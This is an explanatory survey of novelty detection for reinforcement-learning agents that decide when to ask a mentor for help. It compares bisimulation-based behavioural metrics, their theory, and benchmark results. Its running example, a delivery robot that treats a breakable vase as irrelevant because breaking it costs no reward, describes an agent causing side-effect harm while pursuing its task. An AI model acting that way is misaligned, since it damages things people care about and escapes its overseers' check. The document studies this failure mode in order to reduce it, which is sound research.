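# Reward-irrelevant state features in novelty detection: fewer false alarms, missed side effects

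## When an agent should ask for help, and how it can err

Novelty detection tests whether a system's current situation resembles those it has met before. An artificial agent can use it to decide when to stop acting alone and ask for help. One way to define resemblance is by reward, so that two situations count as alike if they lead to the same rewards, now and later, even if they look different. An agent that uses this definition ignores reward-irrelevant features, which are the parts of a situation that make no difference to those rewards. It will not stop work because someone has hung a new picture in the corridor, but it may also fail to stop before knocking over a vase in its way if breaking the vase doesn't affect its rewards.

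### A robot, a vase and a poster

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings at each time step and chooses an action. The action leads to a next state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

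In a simple example, a delivery robot can be in cell 1, in cell 2 or at the goal G. It has three actions: stay, straight and around. Straight and around each move it forward one cell, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to G. Entering G gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. G is absorbing, so the robot never leaves it and gets no further reward there. A vase may stand in cell 1. If it does, going straight out of cell 1 breaks it, while going around leaves it whole. A poster on the wall changes regardless of what the robot does. The full state therefore consists of the robot's cell, the condition of the vase (absent, whole or broken) and the current poster.

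With γ = 0.9, moving on from cell 2 is worth 1, and moving on from cell 1 is worth 0.9 because the reward comes one step later. These values are the same whether the robot goes straight or around, so training gives it no reason to prefer either. Suppose it trained in a corridor without a vase and settled on going straight, and someone then puts a vase in cell 1. That state is now a hazard, because acting as trained causes harm there. A new poster is only a distractor, since it affects neither the reward nor anything else people care about.

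### The novelty score and its two errors

Let X be the set of states that the agent has experienced, and let d be some distance between states. The novelty score of a state s is its distance to the nearest member of X:

N(s) = min d(s, x), taken over all x in X.

The agent asks for help when N(s) exceeds a threshold ε, handing the decision to a mentor, who may be a person or another system. Otherwise it acts alone. Its request rate is the share of time steps at which it asks. Practical detectors often approximate N(s). Deep SVDD, a common one, trains a neural network to map familiar observations into a small sphere and scores each new observation by how far it lands from the centre.

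A false alarm is a request for help in a state where the agent would have acted acceptably alone, as when a robot stops at a new poster. The agent can also miss a hazard, as when the novelty score stays below the threshold and the robot drives into a vase.

False alarms take up the mentor's time and can also wear down the mentor's attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's programming agent asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files, and how users who repeatedly clicked "approve" stopped looking closely at what they approved. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an automatic reviewer matched or outperformed human approval in attacks staged by the company, in outside penetration tests and in real sessions. These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, but it is plausible that repeated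 requests make people less attentive. False alarms can therefore lead indirectly to missed hazards, because a tired mentor may approve an action that would break the vase even though the agent asked about it.

When an agent misses a hazard, the resulting harm may be permanent. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes robots that learn to detect and avoid irreversible states and to request intervention only when they need it. In one example, a robot arm has pushed an object off a table and cannot continue until somebody picks the object up. Breaking a vase is worse, because no later help can restore it.

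### What moving the threshold can do

Raising the threshold ε stops the agent from asking for help in states whose scores lie between the old and new values, and it creates no new requests. If the policy and the set of experiences stay fixed, raising ε therefore can't increase false alarms or reduce missed hazards. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which researchers have handled in different ways.

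*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compares methods at equal request rates rather than setting a penalty for help, because the right penalty varies so much between applications. Its agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere during testing. The thresholds for asking were percentiles of each method's scores on the training levels. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts a fraction α of the average reward per step for each step under the mentor's control. It averages performance over values of α up to 1, at which an agent that always asks earns about nothing. Both measures count harm only if it lowers the environment's reward, so a robot that broke the vase would lose no points on either.

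Setting a threshold on an agent's uncertainty does not ensure that it asks for help at the right time. In CoinRun, asking for help worked better than never asking. But when Trinh and colleagues scored states by the agent's uncertainty about its next action, a threshold at the pth percentile of the training scores gave a request rate of almost exactly p per cent in levels where the coin had been moved. The rate would be the same if nothing had changed, which suggests that moving the coin hardly affected the scores. The agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. An agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability per step, did clearly better than one using the uncertainty scores and about as well as one using Deep SVDD.

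Danesh and colleagues found something similar on a wider range of tasks. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and in several, asking at random with a probability tuned beforehand beat more elaborate methods. How often an agent asks is therefore little evidence of whether it asks at the right times. A novelty score is useful only if requests based on it work better than random requests made equally often.

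### Why distance should matter at all

The case for the rule starts from a problem that trial and error cannot solve. An agent may face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If it has to try them to find out which is which, it will sometimes pick the wrong one first and never recover. A mentor can help, but an agent that needs an answer at every step saves the mentor no work, so it has to apply advice from one state to others.

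Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent sees states but never rewards, and it may ask the mentor to demonstrate an action. As the number of time steps T grows, both its average shortfall against the mentor's performance and its rate of requests must go to zero.

The assumption that makes this possible is local generalisation: what the mentor shows to be safe in one state is probably safe in a similar one. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable error, when the agent takes action a in s. Plaut and colleagues assume that there is a constant L such that, for all states s and s′,

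|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · d(s, s′).

Both terms on the left measure safety in the same state s, one for the action the mentor would take there and the other for an action borrowed from s′. If L is 2 and the two states are 0.01 apart, borrowing the action changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most two percentage points.

The algorithm runs an ordinary learning method in the background, which proposes an action by predicting what the mentor would do. The agent then finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that action. If that state is more than ε away, the agent asks for help, copies the mentor and stores the new state. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also queries the mentor at random some of the time so that the background method keeps learning. This test is stricter than the plain novelty score above, because a robot about to go straight needs a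 nearby state in which the mentor went straight, however many similar states it has passed through on its own. The guarantee does not cover an agent that measures its distance from every state it has visited.

The method works because whenever the agent acts alone, the mentor has approved the same action in some state within ε, so a mistake reduces safety by at most Lε. If the background method makes at most R mistakes, the total loss is at most LεR. A small ε limits the harm from each mistake, but it also means more requests, because the stored states have to cover the space of possible situations in patches of size ε. In n dimensions, the number of patches grows like 1/εⁿ. Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), so it shrinks slowly as the horizon T gets longer. The total loss of safety then goes to zero, while the number of requests grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than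 T. They also prove that an agent with this property earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in the long run, even when some actions are irreversible.

Even if the number of help requests grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, the agent can still ask very often. Leaving out constants, over a million steps in a two-dimensional state space, it would ask for help on about 10 per cent of them. In ten dimensions it would ask on about 53 per cent, and camera images have far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a starting set of recorded data might improve the figures considerably.

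The result also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) had already shown in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without this condition, any algorithm whose request rate goes to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also showed that a simple class does not protect the agent if local generalisation fails. Their construction divides a line into many short sections, and the mentor acts differently in only one of them. An agent that rarely asks for help will probably not ask in that section, where one wrong action is fatal.

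An agent can also decide when to ask for help without measuring distances. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, a paper from 2026, the agent keeps a weighted mixture of hypotheses about its environment and defers to a mentor when the value it expects falls too low. With a broad enough mixture, it can never rule out that some event it has not yet seen will bring the worst possible reward from then on, so novelty triggers caution without any explicit score. The agent still comes to defer only rarely over time. The usual objection, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell raise against Bayesian methods in general, is that such calculations become intractable in complex environments. A nearest-neighbour distance is much easier to compute.

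### Which distance?

Plaut and colleagues leave open where that distance comes from. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant stored state, not L or an explicit encoding of states. They give the example of two X-rays, with spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres, that would normally indicate much the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, an encoding that recorded size as a plain number would put the two images too close together, and a better encoding would separate them. They also concede that the algorithm relies on computing distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has.

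The inequality does constrain the choice of distances, though, because distances that are too small can violate it. Distances that are larger than necessary still satisfy it and only lead to extra requests for help. If d(s, s′) is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so the mentor's action in either state must be exactly as safe in the other state as the action the mentor would choose there. Giving distinct states distance zero is called collapse, and the theory permits it only where the mentor's advice is interchangeable in this sense.

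Candidate distances fall into two broad families. Generic distances ignore the reward and compare, for instance, pixels or the features of a network trained to reconstruct images. Behavioural metrics compare states by their rewards and by where they lead; the standard one, the bisimulation metric, does this recursively. Suppose a new poster changes 20 per cent of the pixels in the robot's camera image, the vase changes 1 per cent, and the generic distance is the share of changed pixels. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the robot stops at each new poster but drives through the vase; with half a per cent, it stops for both. No threshold makes it stop for the vase alone, because the poster always scores higher. A behavioural metric puts both changes at distance zero, since neither alters any present or future reward. The robot then no longer stops for posters, but it also never asks about the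 vase, although a mentor who cared about the vase would have gone around it.

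## What a bisimulation metric treats as the same state

The argument for putting the poster and the vase at distance zero is harder to apply when transitions are random or when two states are only nearly alike. The bisimulation metric covers both cases. It was developed from a yes-or-no test of whether two states are equivalent.

### From equivalence to distance

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to next states that are themselves bisimilar. Because this definition is circular, the formal version starts with a division of the states into classes. The division is a bisimulation relation if any two states in the same class have, for every action a, the same reward r(s, a) and the same probability of moving to each class. Bisimilarity is the coarsest such division, the one that merges as many states as this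 condition allows.

For the delivery robot, we can find it by starting with all states in a single class and splitting only where the condition fails. Cell 2 splits off first, because moving on from there earns 1 and moving on from anywhere else earns 0. Cell 1 then separates from the goal G, because moving on from cell 1 leads to cell 2 and nothing leads out of G. No further split is needed. Each of the three classes contains all the states with the robot in one position, whatever the poster or the condition of the vase.

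*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) gives an example with four states. (A Markov decision process is a set of states and actions with transition probabilities and rewards.) Two of the four lead to a rewarding state with slightly different probabilities, and bisimulation puts them in separate classes however small the difference. Estimated probabilities nearly always differ a little, so an agent using bisimulation to compare states would hardly ever recognise one as familiar.

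A metric replaces the yes or no with a number that shrinks as the differences shrink. Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, write it as

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(d)(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) ].

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, P(·|s, a) is the distribution of next states after action a in state s, and W(d) is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose one distribution puts the robot in cell 1 or cell 2 with equal probability and the other always puts it in G. If G is at distance 0.9 from cell 1 and 1 from cell 2, the Wasserstein distance is the average, 0.95.

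Because d appears on both sides of the equation, it has to be found as a fixed point, a distance that the right-hand side returns unchanged. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that applying the right-hand side to two candidate distances reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. There is therefore exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it from any starting distance. The resulting d is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. This makes it a pseudometric, because a true metric never gives distinct points distance zero.

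### The robot's distances

The robot's moves are deterministic, so the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two next states. Going straight and going around have the same rewards and destinations, so there are only two cases to compare, moving on and staying.

For G and cell 2, moving on earns 0 in G and 1 in cell 2, and both moves end in G, so this action contributes 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 1. Staying contributes 0.9 · d(G, 2), which is less than d(G, 2) and so can't be the maximum. So d(G, 2) = 1. For G and cell 1, moving on earns nothing in either, and the next states are G and cell 2, so d(G, 1) = 0.9 · 1 = 0.9. For cells 1 and 2, moving on gives a reward difference of 1, and the next states are cell 2 and G, so d(1, 2) = 1 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.9.

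Repeated application from zero gives the same numbers after two passes:

| Pass | d(G, 2) | d(G, 1) | d(1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

After the first pass, the metric reflects only differences in immediate reward, so the distance between cell 1 and the goal is still zero. The second pass adds differences in reward one step later. A longer corridor would need more passes before the reward at the end separated the cells at the beginning.

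Cells 1 and 2 are furthest apart, even though their optimal values, 0.9 and 1, are almost equal, because the metric compares the rewards step by step under the same action. On the first move, the robot in cell 2 gets a reward and the robot in cell 1 doesn't; on the second, the reverse happens. These differences nearly cancel in the values but add up in the metric. In general, the optimal values V* of two states satisfy |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t), so states that are close together must have similar values, but the converse need not hold.

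This is the metric's main guarantee, and it concerns the training reward. It does not establish local generalisation, the safety condition that Plaut and colleagues assume, unless the reward already reflects everything the mentor would count as harm.

### Why noise drops out

For changing posters, the zero distance follows from a general model. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, use the exogenous block model, in which the agent receives an observation such as a camera image, and a hidden state lies behind it. "Block" means that no two hidden states can produce the same observation, so each image determines its hidden state. "Exogenous" means that the hidden state splits into a task part s and a noise part ξ with two properties. The reward depends only on s and the action. And the transition probabilities factor,

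p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ),

so the noise evolves alone, neither influencing the task part nor responding to the agent. A poster that changes on its own schedule fits this description. A wet floor doesn't, because it changes where the robot ends up.

Now take two observations x and y with the same task part s and different noise, for example cell 1 with a red poster and cell 1 with a blue one. Luo and colleagues prove d(x, y) = 0 by following the passes of the calculation above:

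1. At the start all distances are zero, so every pair of observations with the same task part has distance zero.
2. Suppose that this still holds after n passes. In the next pass the reward term for x and y is zero whatever the action, because the reward depends only on s and a.
3. For the next-state term, pair the successors of x and y as follows. Draw the next task part s′ once and use it for both. Draw the two noise parts separately, each from its own predecessor. Taken alone, each side then has the right distribution, because the task part and the noise move independently.
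4. Every such pair shares s′ and so, by step 2, has distance zero. The average over the pairs is therefore zero too. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average that any pairing achieves, so it must also be zero.
5. Both terms vanish for every action. The distance stays zero after n + 1 passes, hence after any number of passes, and also in the limit.

The proof does not require the agent to have seen the poster before. If the robot has been in cell 1 even once, cell 1 with a new poster has a novelty score of exactly zero, so it raises no false alarm at any threshold.

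Step 3 depends on the Wasserstein distance. Ferns, Castro and colleagues also consider a variant that takes less computation. It replaces the Wasserstein distance with total variation, which measures how much two distributions differ over exact next states and ignores how similar those states are. Suppose the red poster stays red and the blue one stays blue. The two observations then have no next state in common, so the total variation is 1, its maximum. With γ = 0.9 and a largest reward difference of 1, the variant gives them a distance of 0.9 · 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, out of a maximum of 10. Using total variation would therefore make the poster one of the most novel things the robot could meet.

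The proof does not cover the vase, because the robot's actions can break it, which makes it part of s. The metric still assigns distance zero to states that differ only in whether the vase is broken, because it merges all states that cannot be distinguished by any sequence of rewards, even if their task parts differ.

### Shortcuts for large problems

Exact distances take a lot of computation. In *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns and colleagues report that the plain exact method took 41 seconds on a 36-state grid world at γ = 0.9 and did not finish on a 100-state grid. Even with today's faster computers, the states behind camera images can't be listed and compared in pairs. Practical methods therefore train an encoder so that distances between its output vectors approximate a behavioural metric, usually one that is easier to estimate.

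The most common choice comes from *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019). It drops the maximum over actions and compares only what a given policy π does:

d^π(s, t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γ · W(d^π)(P^π(·|s), P^π(·|t)),

where r^π and P^π are the reward and the next-state distribution averaged over the policy's choice of action. This avoids searching through all actions, which is impractical when an action is, say, a set of continuous motor forces. It also avoids counting differences that arise only under actions the agent would never take.

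The drawback is that the distance also depends on the policy's own habits. Luo and colleagues prove that observations differing only in noise still have distance zero if the policy chooses its actions with the same probabilities in both. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) calls such a policy endogenous. Luo and colleagues also show that an optimal policy need not be endogenous, using a case in which two actions are equally good. In a version of their case set in the robot's corridor, one exit at a fork gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the task. The other gives no reward but leads to a cell from which the next move gives a reward of 1, which is also worth 0.9 after discounting. A policy that takes the first exit under a red poster and the second under a blue one is still optimal, but the distance between the two observations is now 0.9 + 0.9 · 1 =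 1.8. Training on reward alone does not discourage this habit, and a policy that has it makes the poster a source of false alarms again.

There is also a problem in the other direction, because the policy-dependent metric puts two states at distance zero if they differ only in what would follow from an action the agent never chooses. That is reasonable for predicting the agent's own rewards but less so for deciding when to ask for help, since the mentor is useful precisely when the right action is one the agent wouldn't have chosen.

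*MICo* (2021) goes further and does away with the Wasserstein distance. It draws the next states of s and t independently and averages the distance between them, which requires only recorded transitions and no search for the best pairing. Written u^π, the MICo distance satisfies

u^π(s, t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γ · E[u^π(s′, t′)], with s′ and t′ drawn independently.

This measure gives the same numbers as before in a deterministic corridor where the robot always goes straight. Now add a slippery cell 0, from which going straight lands the robot in cell 1 or cell 2 with equal probability. Two independent draws land in different cells half the time, and those cells are 1.9 apart, so the distance from cell 0 to itself is 0.9 · 0.5 · 1.9 = 0.855. Two views of cell 0 with different posters are also 0.855 apart. The distance from cell 0 to the goal is 0.9 · (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.855, the same as its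 distance to itself. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot would ask for help in cell 0 however often it had been there before.

MICo's training loss accommodates these self-distances by design. MICo computes the distance between two encodings as half the sum of their squared lengths plus a multiple of the angular distance between them. Identical encodings have an angle of zero, so the self-distance comes entirely from their lengths, and a novelty detector could use the angle alone. SimSR, a successor, builds on the cosine distance, which is always zero between a vector and itself. But when transitions are random, the right-hand side of the recursion can be positive for a state paired with itself, so no encoder can satisfy the recursion exactly.

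Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) revise the reward term in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. In each of their two example states, the policy picks at random between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward 1. The states have only one action in common. Both have an average reward of 1/2, so the reward term of the policy-dependent metric is zero. The total distance in their example is also zero, even though the policy behaves differently in the two states. They propose averaging the absolute differences between individual rewards: E|r(s, a) − r(t, b)|, with a and b drawn independently from the policy's choices in s and t. The four equally likely pairs of rewards differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the new reward term is 1/2.

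The new term is never smaller than the old one, which Zhang and colleagues count as an advantage because it makes representations more distinctive. But the same calculation puts the first of their states 1/2 away from itself. For novelty detection, this is the same kind of drawback as MICo's, since a policy that acts at random would make familiar states look unfamiliar. The other half of their proposal may be more useful here. They first define the distance between state-action pairs, so that the reward term compares two particular actions, and then average over the policy. If rewards aren't random, a pair has no reward difference from itself. This distance would suit the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, which looks for the nearest state where the mentor took a particular action. Random next states can still add to a pair's distance from itself, because Zhang and colleagues draw them independently,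 as MICo does. They report better performance on simulated control tasks, but that measures how well agents act and doesn't show which states a detector should call familiar.

Training an encoder on any of these metrics introduces further departures from the theory. Luo and colleagues point out that the recorded rewards usually come from earlier versions of the policy, that the transition model is itself learned, and that other training losses also shape the encoder. Measurements are needed to tell whether the resulting encoder still filters out noise.

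### How the reward sets the scale

All these distances are in units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes every distance ten times larger, so a previously sensible threshold triggers far more requests.

The largest possible distance follows from the definition. Let R be the largest difference in reward between any two states under the same action, and D the largest distance between any two states. The next states can't be more than D apart either, so D ≤ R + γD, and therefore

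D ≤ R / (1 − γ).

For the robot, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, so the bound is 10. Two states could be that far apart only if their rewards differed by 1 on every step forever. The robot collects only one reward, so the largest distance between its states is 1.9.

If R is zero, D is zero, so when the reward is always the same, the metric treats all states as one, however much they differ and whatever happens in them. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup illustrate this with a four-state example in which removing the single reward makes all four states bisimilar. A novelty score based on such a metric is zero everywhere, so the agent never asks at any positive threshold.

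With the policy-dependent metric, a designer can accidentally create nearly the same conditions as training without any reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove that the bound for this metric depends on the differences in reward that the current policy encounters. A robot that always stays in its cell gets no reward anywhere, so all its states are at distance zero, even though the full metric would keep its three positions apart. Much the same often happens early in training when rewards are rare.

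They also show that if transitions are deterministic and states are drawn from the policy's long-run distribution, the mean distance between two states equals the mean difference in their rewards divided by 1 − γ. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 on one step in a thousand. Two randomly chosen states then differ in reward about 0.2 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9, their mean distance is about 0.02 on a scale that runs to 10, so most pairs of states are nearly indistinguishable. In a test on a pole-balancing task, the measured ratio of the two averages settled at the predicted value.

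Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found the opposite failure on the same task: encodings that grew without limit. They made rewards rare by shrinking the range of rewarded angles to 1 per cent of its usual size, then trained Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), an established method that fits an encoder to the policy-dependent metric. The learned transition model can predict next states outside the range of existing encodings, and because the metric is recursive, each such prediction increases the distances further. Confining the encodings to a ball whose diameter matches the theoretical bound stopped the growth, and the agent then learned the task. This constraint doesn't prevent collapse, so they also added a curiosity reward and a second training task, predicting the agent's actions.

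A fixed range can also be too narrow. As Luo and colleagues note, the cosine distance can't exceed 2, so an encoder that uses it can't represent larger behavioural distances. With γ = 0.9, the theoretical maximum fits into that range only if rewards differ by no more than 0.2. In *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore rescale the rewards to suit the distance, and they warn that a badly chosen scale can itself cause collapse. If the rewards are rescaled, the threshold for asking has to be adjusted to match.

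### Intended invariance and accidental collapse

Research on classifier uncertainty treats feature collapse, in which an encoder gives different inputs nearly the same features, as a defect. Training a network only to tell cats from dogs does not require it to keep the features that distinguish a fox from a dog. If its encoder gives a fox nearly the same features as a dog in the training set, a distance computed on those features will make the fox look familiar, and the classifier will confidently label it a dog. Deep SVDD is vulnerable to an extreme version of this, because a network that maps every input to the centre of the sphere fits its training data perfectly.

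The distance between two posters is zero by the definition of the metric, and an exact calculation with unlimited data would also give zero. Feature collapse, by contrast, is an encoder error that loses a distinction its users wanted to keep. The collapse under rare rewards is an intermediate case, because the distance is correctly zero for the current policy but would become positive if the agent found the reward.

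The difference matters when someone tries to repair the encoder. One common remedy for feature collapse limits how far a network may shrink the distances between its inputs, so that clearly different images get different features. In a robot's encoder this would separate the fox from the dog, but it would also separate the red poster from the blue one, undoing the invariance the behavioural metric was chosen to provide. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong acknowledge that their own method carries the opposite danger, because removing information that seems irrelevant to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent has not met.

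An encoder trained on a behavioural metric can learn wrong distances in addition to the intended invariance. Zang and colleagues describe how this happens when data are incomplete. Suppose a dataset contains one transition from each of two states, both with reward zero, and nothing about what follows. The true distance between the two states is zero, but an encoder that puts them 9 apart and their successors 10 apart also satisfies the recursion, since 9 = 0 + 0.9 · 10. So would any other pair of distances in the same ratio, so a training error of zero doesn't prove that the distances are right.

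Zang and colleagues study agents that learn from a fixed dataset, where such gaps are common. They are unavoidable for a novelty detector, because the metric is defined by the rewards and next states that follow each action, and the agent has not yet acted in a state that is new to it. When the robot enters an unfamiliar room, the room's novelty score depends on how the encoder extrapolates from familiar rooms.

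## Do behavioural metrics reduce false alarms from visual distractors?

A behavioural metric should spare the mentor needless requests if the exact metric puts states that differ only in a distractor at distance zero, and a trained encoder comes close enough to that metric that a new background leaves the novelty score below the threshold. The first condition has been proved, at least for the bisimulation metric and for noise that evolves on its own. The second depends on what encoders learn in practice and on how a designer sets the threshold.

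### Measuring what an encoder filters out

Most earlier work judged these encoders by the rewards their agents collected. That is indirect evidence, because an agent can do well with an encoder full of background detail if its policy has learned not to use it. Luo and colleagues therefore also measured the encoders themselves. For an observation x that the agent meets, they generate positive examples, which show the same task state with different noise, and negative examples, which they draw at random from the agent's other observations. Pos is the average distance between the encoding of x and those of its positive examples, and Neg is the same average for negative examples. Their denoising factor is

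DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

Suppose the encodings of cell 1 with different posters are 0.2 apart on average, and the encodings of randomly chosen observations are 1.0 apart. The denoising factor is then 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. An encoder that removes all noise has Pos = 0 and a factor of 1. If changing the poster moves the encoding as far as changing the whole situation, the factor is 0.

An encoder can have a factor of 1 and still discard information the task requires. For example, if it gives cells 1 and 2 the same vector and the goal a different one, Pos is zero and Neg is positive, so the factor is 1 even though the encoder can't tell the two cells apart. The factor is therefore useful for assessing false alarms but of little use for assessing missed hazards.

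Luo and colleagues compared five metric-learning methods on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged body run. The methods were DBC, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's bounded version of DBC, MICo, SimSR and RAP. RAP corrects the reward term for randomness in the policy's own actions. It takes the mean squared difference between the rewards in two states, subtracts the variance of the rewards in each, and takes the square root of the result. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, where both states give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the mean squared difference is 1/2 and each variance is 1/4. The corrected term is zero, so randomly chosen actions no longer make a familiar state look unfamiliar through the reward term.

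The comparison also included two baselines without a behavioural metric. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains its encoder only through learning to act. DeepMDP also trains the encoder to predict the next reward and to make the next encoding predictable from the current encoding and the action (self-prediction).

The study covers 370 combinations of task and noise. In 20 tasks, the agent receives a list of numbers describing its body's state, to which Luo and colleagues added between 2 and 128 random numbers. In a harder variant, they also mixed the random numbers with the useful ones, so that no single input was purely noise. In 14 other tasks, the agent receives camera images with a background that is either plain or filled with a photograph, a video or random pixels. The photographs and videos were shown in both greyscale and colour.

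### What the comparison found

SimSR had the highest returns and denoising factors in most tasks with numerical inputs, and RAP did best in most image tasks. DBC, a common reference point in this literature, consistently came last. SAC and DeepMDP performed well on both kinds of input, which counts against the claim that a metric is needed to cope with distractors. Greyscale video, the usual test in earlier papers, was not much harder for them than a plain background. Good results on that test are therefore weak evidence that an encoder filters anything out. Random pixels were the hardest background.

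Many of the differences between methods came from normalisation, which has nothing to do with rewards. Layer normalisation rescales each encoding so that its components have a standard mean and spread. The image encoders had it from the start, but most of the encoders for numerical inputs did not. SimSR was an exception, since it scales every encoding to length 1. Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation to all the methods on six tasks with numerical inputs, where the maximum return is 1,000. Averaging their results over the six tasks gives:

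| Method | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC, bounded | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

With normalisation, DeepMDP more than doubled its average and caught up with SimSR, although SAC's return on the running task fell from 635 to 535. Anyone comparing SimSR with an unnormalised DeepMDP would therefore have credited the behavioural metric with an advantage that normalisation can provide.

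By removing self-prediction, Luo and colleagues showed that SimSR's success on these tasks also depended on it. This is probably because fresh random noise makes an encoding that contains it unpredictable, so training for predictability pushes the noise out. The same explanation doesn't apply to the study's background videos, which repeat in a fixed order. Each frame can be predicted from the one before, so an encoder could keep track of the video without doing worse at self-prediction.

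To isolate the metric's contribution, Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, using data collected by an ordinary SAC agent. Because the same kind of agent collected the data for every method, differences in the denoising factor reflect the encoder more than the states the agent happened to visit. The metric loss filtered out some noise, but generally less than self-prediction alone. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't help further, and adding reward prediction helped little. Layer normalisation helped the self-predictive encoders a great deal and the metric encoders only modestly. MICo's denoising factors stayed low, which is consistent with it assigning a positive distance even between a state and itself.

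Luo and colleagues also cite supporting evidence from an earlier comparison by Tomar and colleagues, in which a simple baseline with reward prediction and self-prediction did better than DBC on image tasks with distractors. The isolated experiments cover only six tasks, all with numerical inputs, so they don't show how much a metric might help with photographs or video. They do weaken the inference from what the exact metric ignores to what a trained encoder ignores. An encoder trained with a metric may filter out distractors well, but most of that ability may come from something other than the metric.

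Self-prediction doesn't use the reward, so a designer might be able to filter out some noise without merging all the states that the reward fails to distinguish. However, self-prediction doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps information about the vase, because an encoder that maps every image to the same vector predicts its next output perfectly.

### Backgrounds the encoder has never seen

A novelty detector has to handle distractors that were absent from training. Luo and colleagues tested how well methods handle such distractors on the 14 image tasks, using one set of photographs or videos for training and another for evaluation. All the methods did poorly with photographs, both grey and coloured. They did better with videos, probably because videos show the encoder many different backgrounds. Even SAC lost little reward on unseen greyscale clips, but coloured video was significantly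 harder.

The still photograph is the closest match to the robot's poster, because the background stays the same throughout training and then someone changes it. The training data contain no two images with the same task state and different backgrounds, so no training loss pushes the encoder to represent such images alike. The encoder therefore has to extrapolate when it meets a new poster. This makes the metric's guarantee least reliable for a robot trained in one unchanging corridor, which is also the robot most likely to flag a new poster as novel. Varying the backgrounds during training should help, although the results with coloured video suggest that it isn't always enough.

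### From small distances to fewer alarms

Even an encoder with a high denoising factor can produce many false alarms. The factor compares average distances, whereas an alarm depends on the distance to the nearest experience and on the threshold. Suppose an encoder puts familiar posters 0.01 apart, new posters 0.03 from any familiar one, and random observations 1 apart. The factor for new posters is 0.97/1.03, or about 0.94. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.02, just above the scores seen in training, the robot still stops at every new poster. With a threshold of 0.5, it stops at none, but it also misses any task change that moves the encoding by less than 0.5.

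Setting the threshold from training scores, as Trinh and colleagues did in CoinRun, can increase false alarms. The better an encoder filters the noise it has trained on, the lower the training scores and the threshold, and the less new noise it takes to trigger a request for help. The designer therefore needs to hold some backgrounds out of training to estimate how high unfamiliar but harmless images will score.

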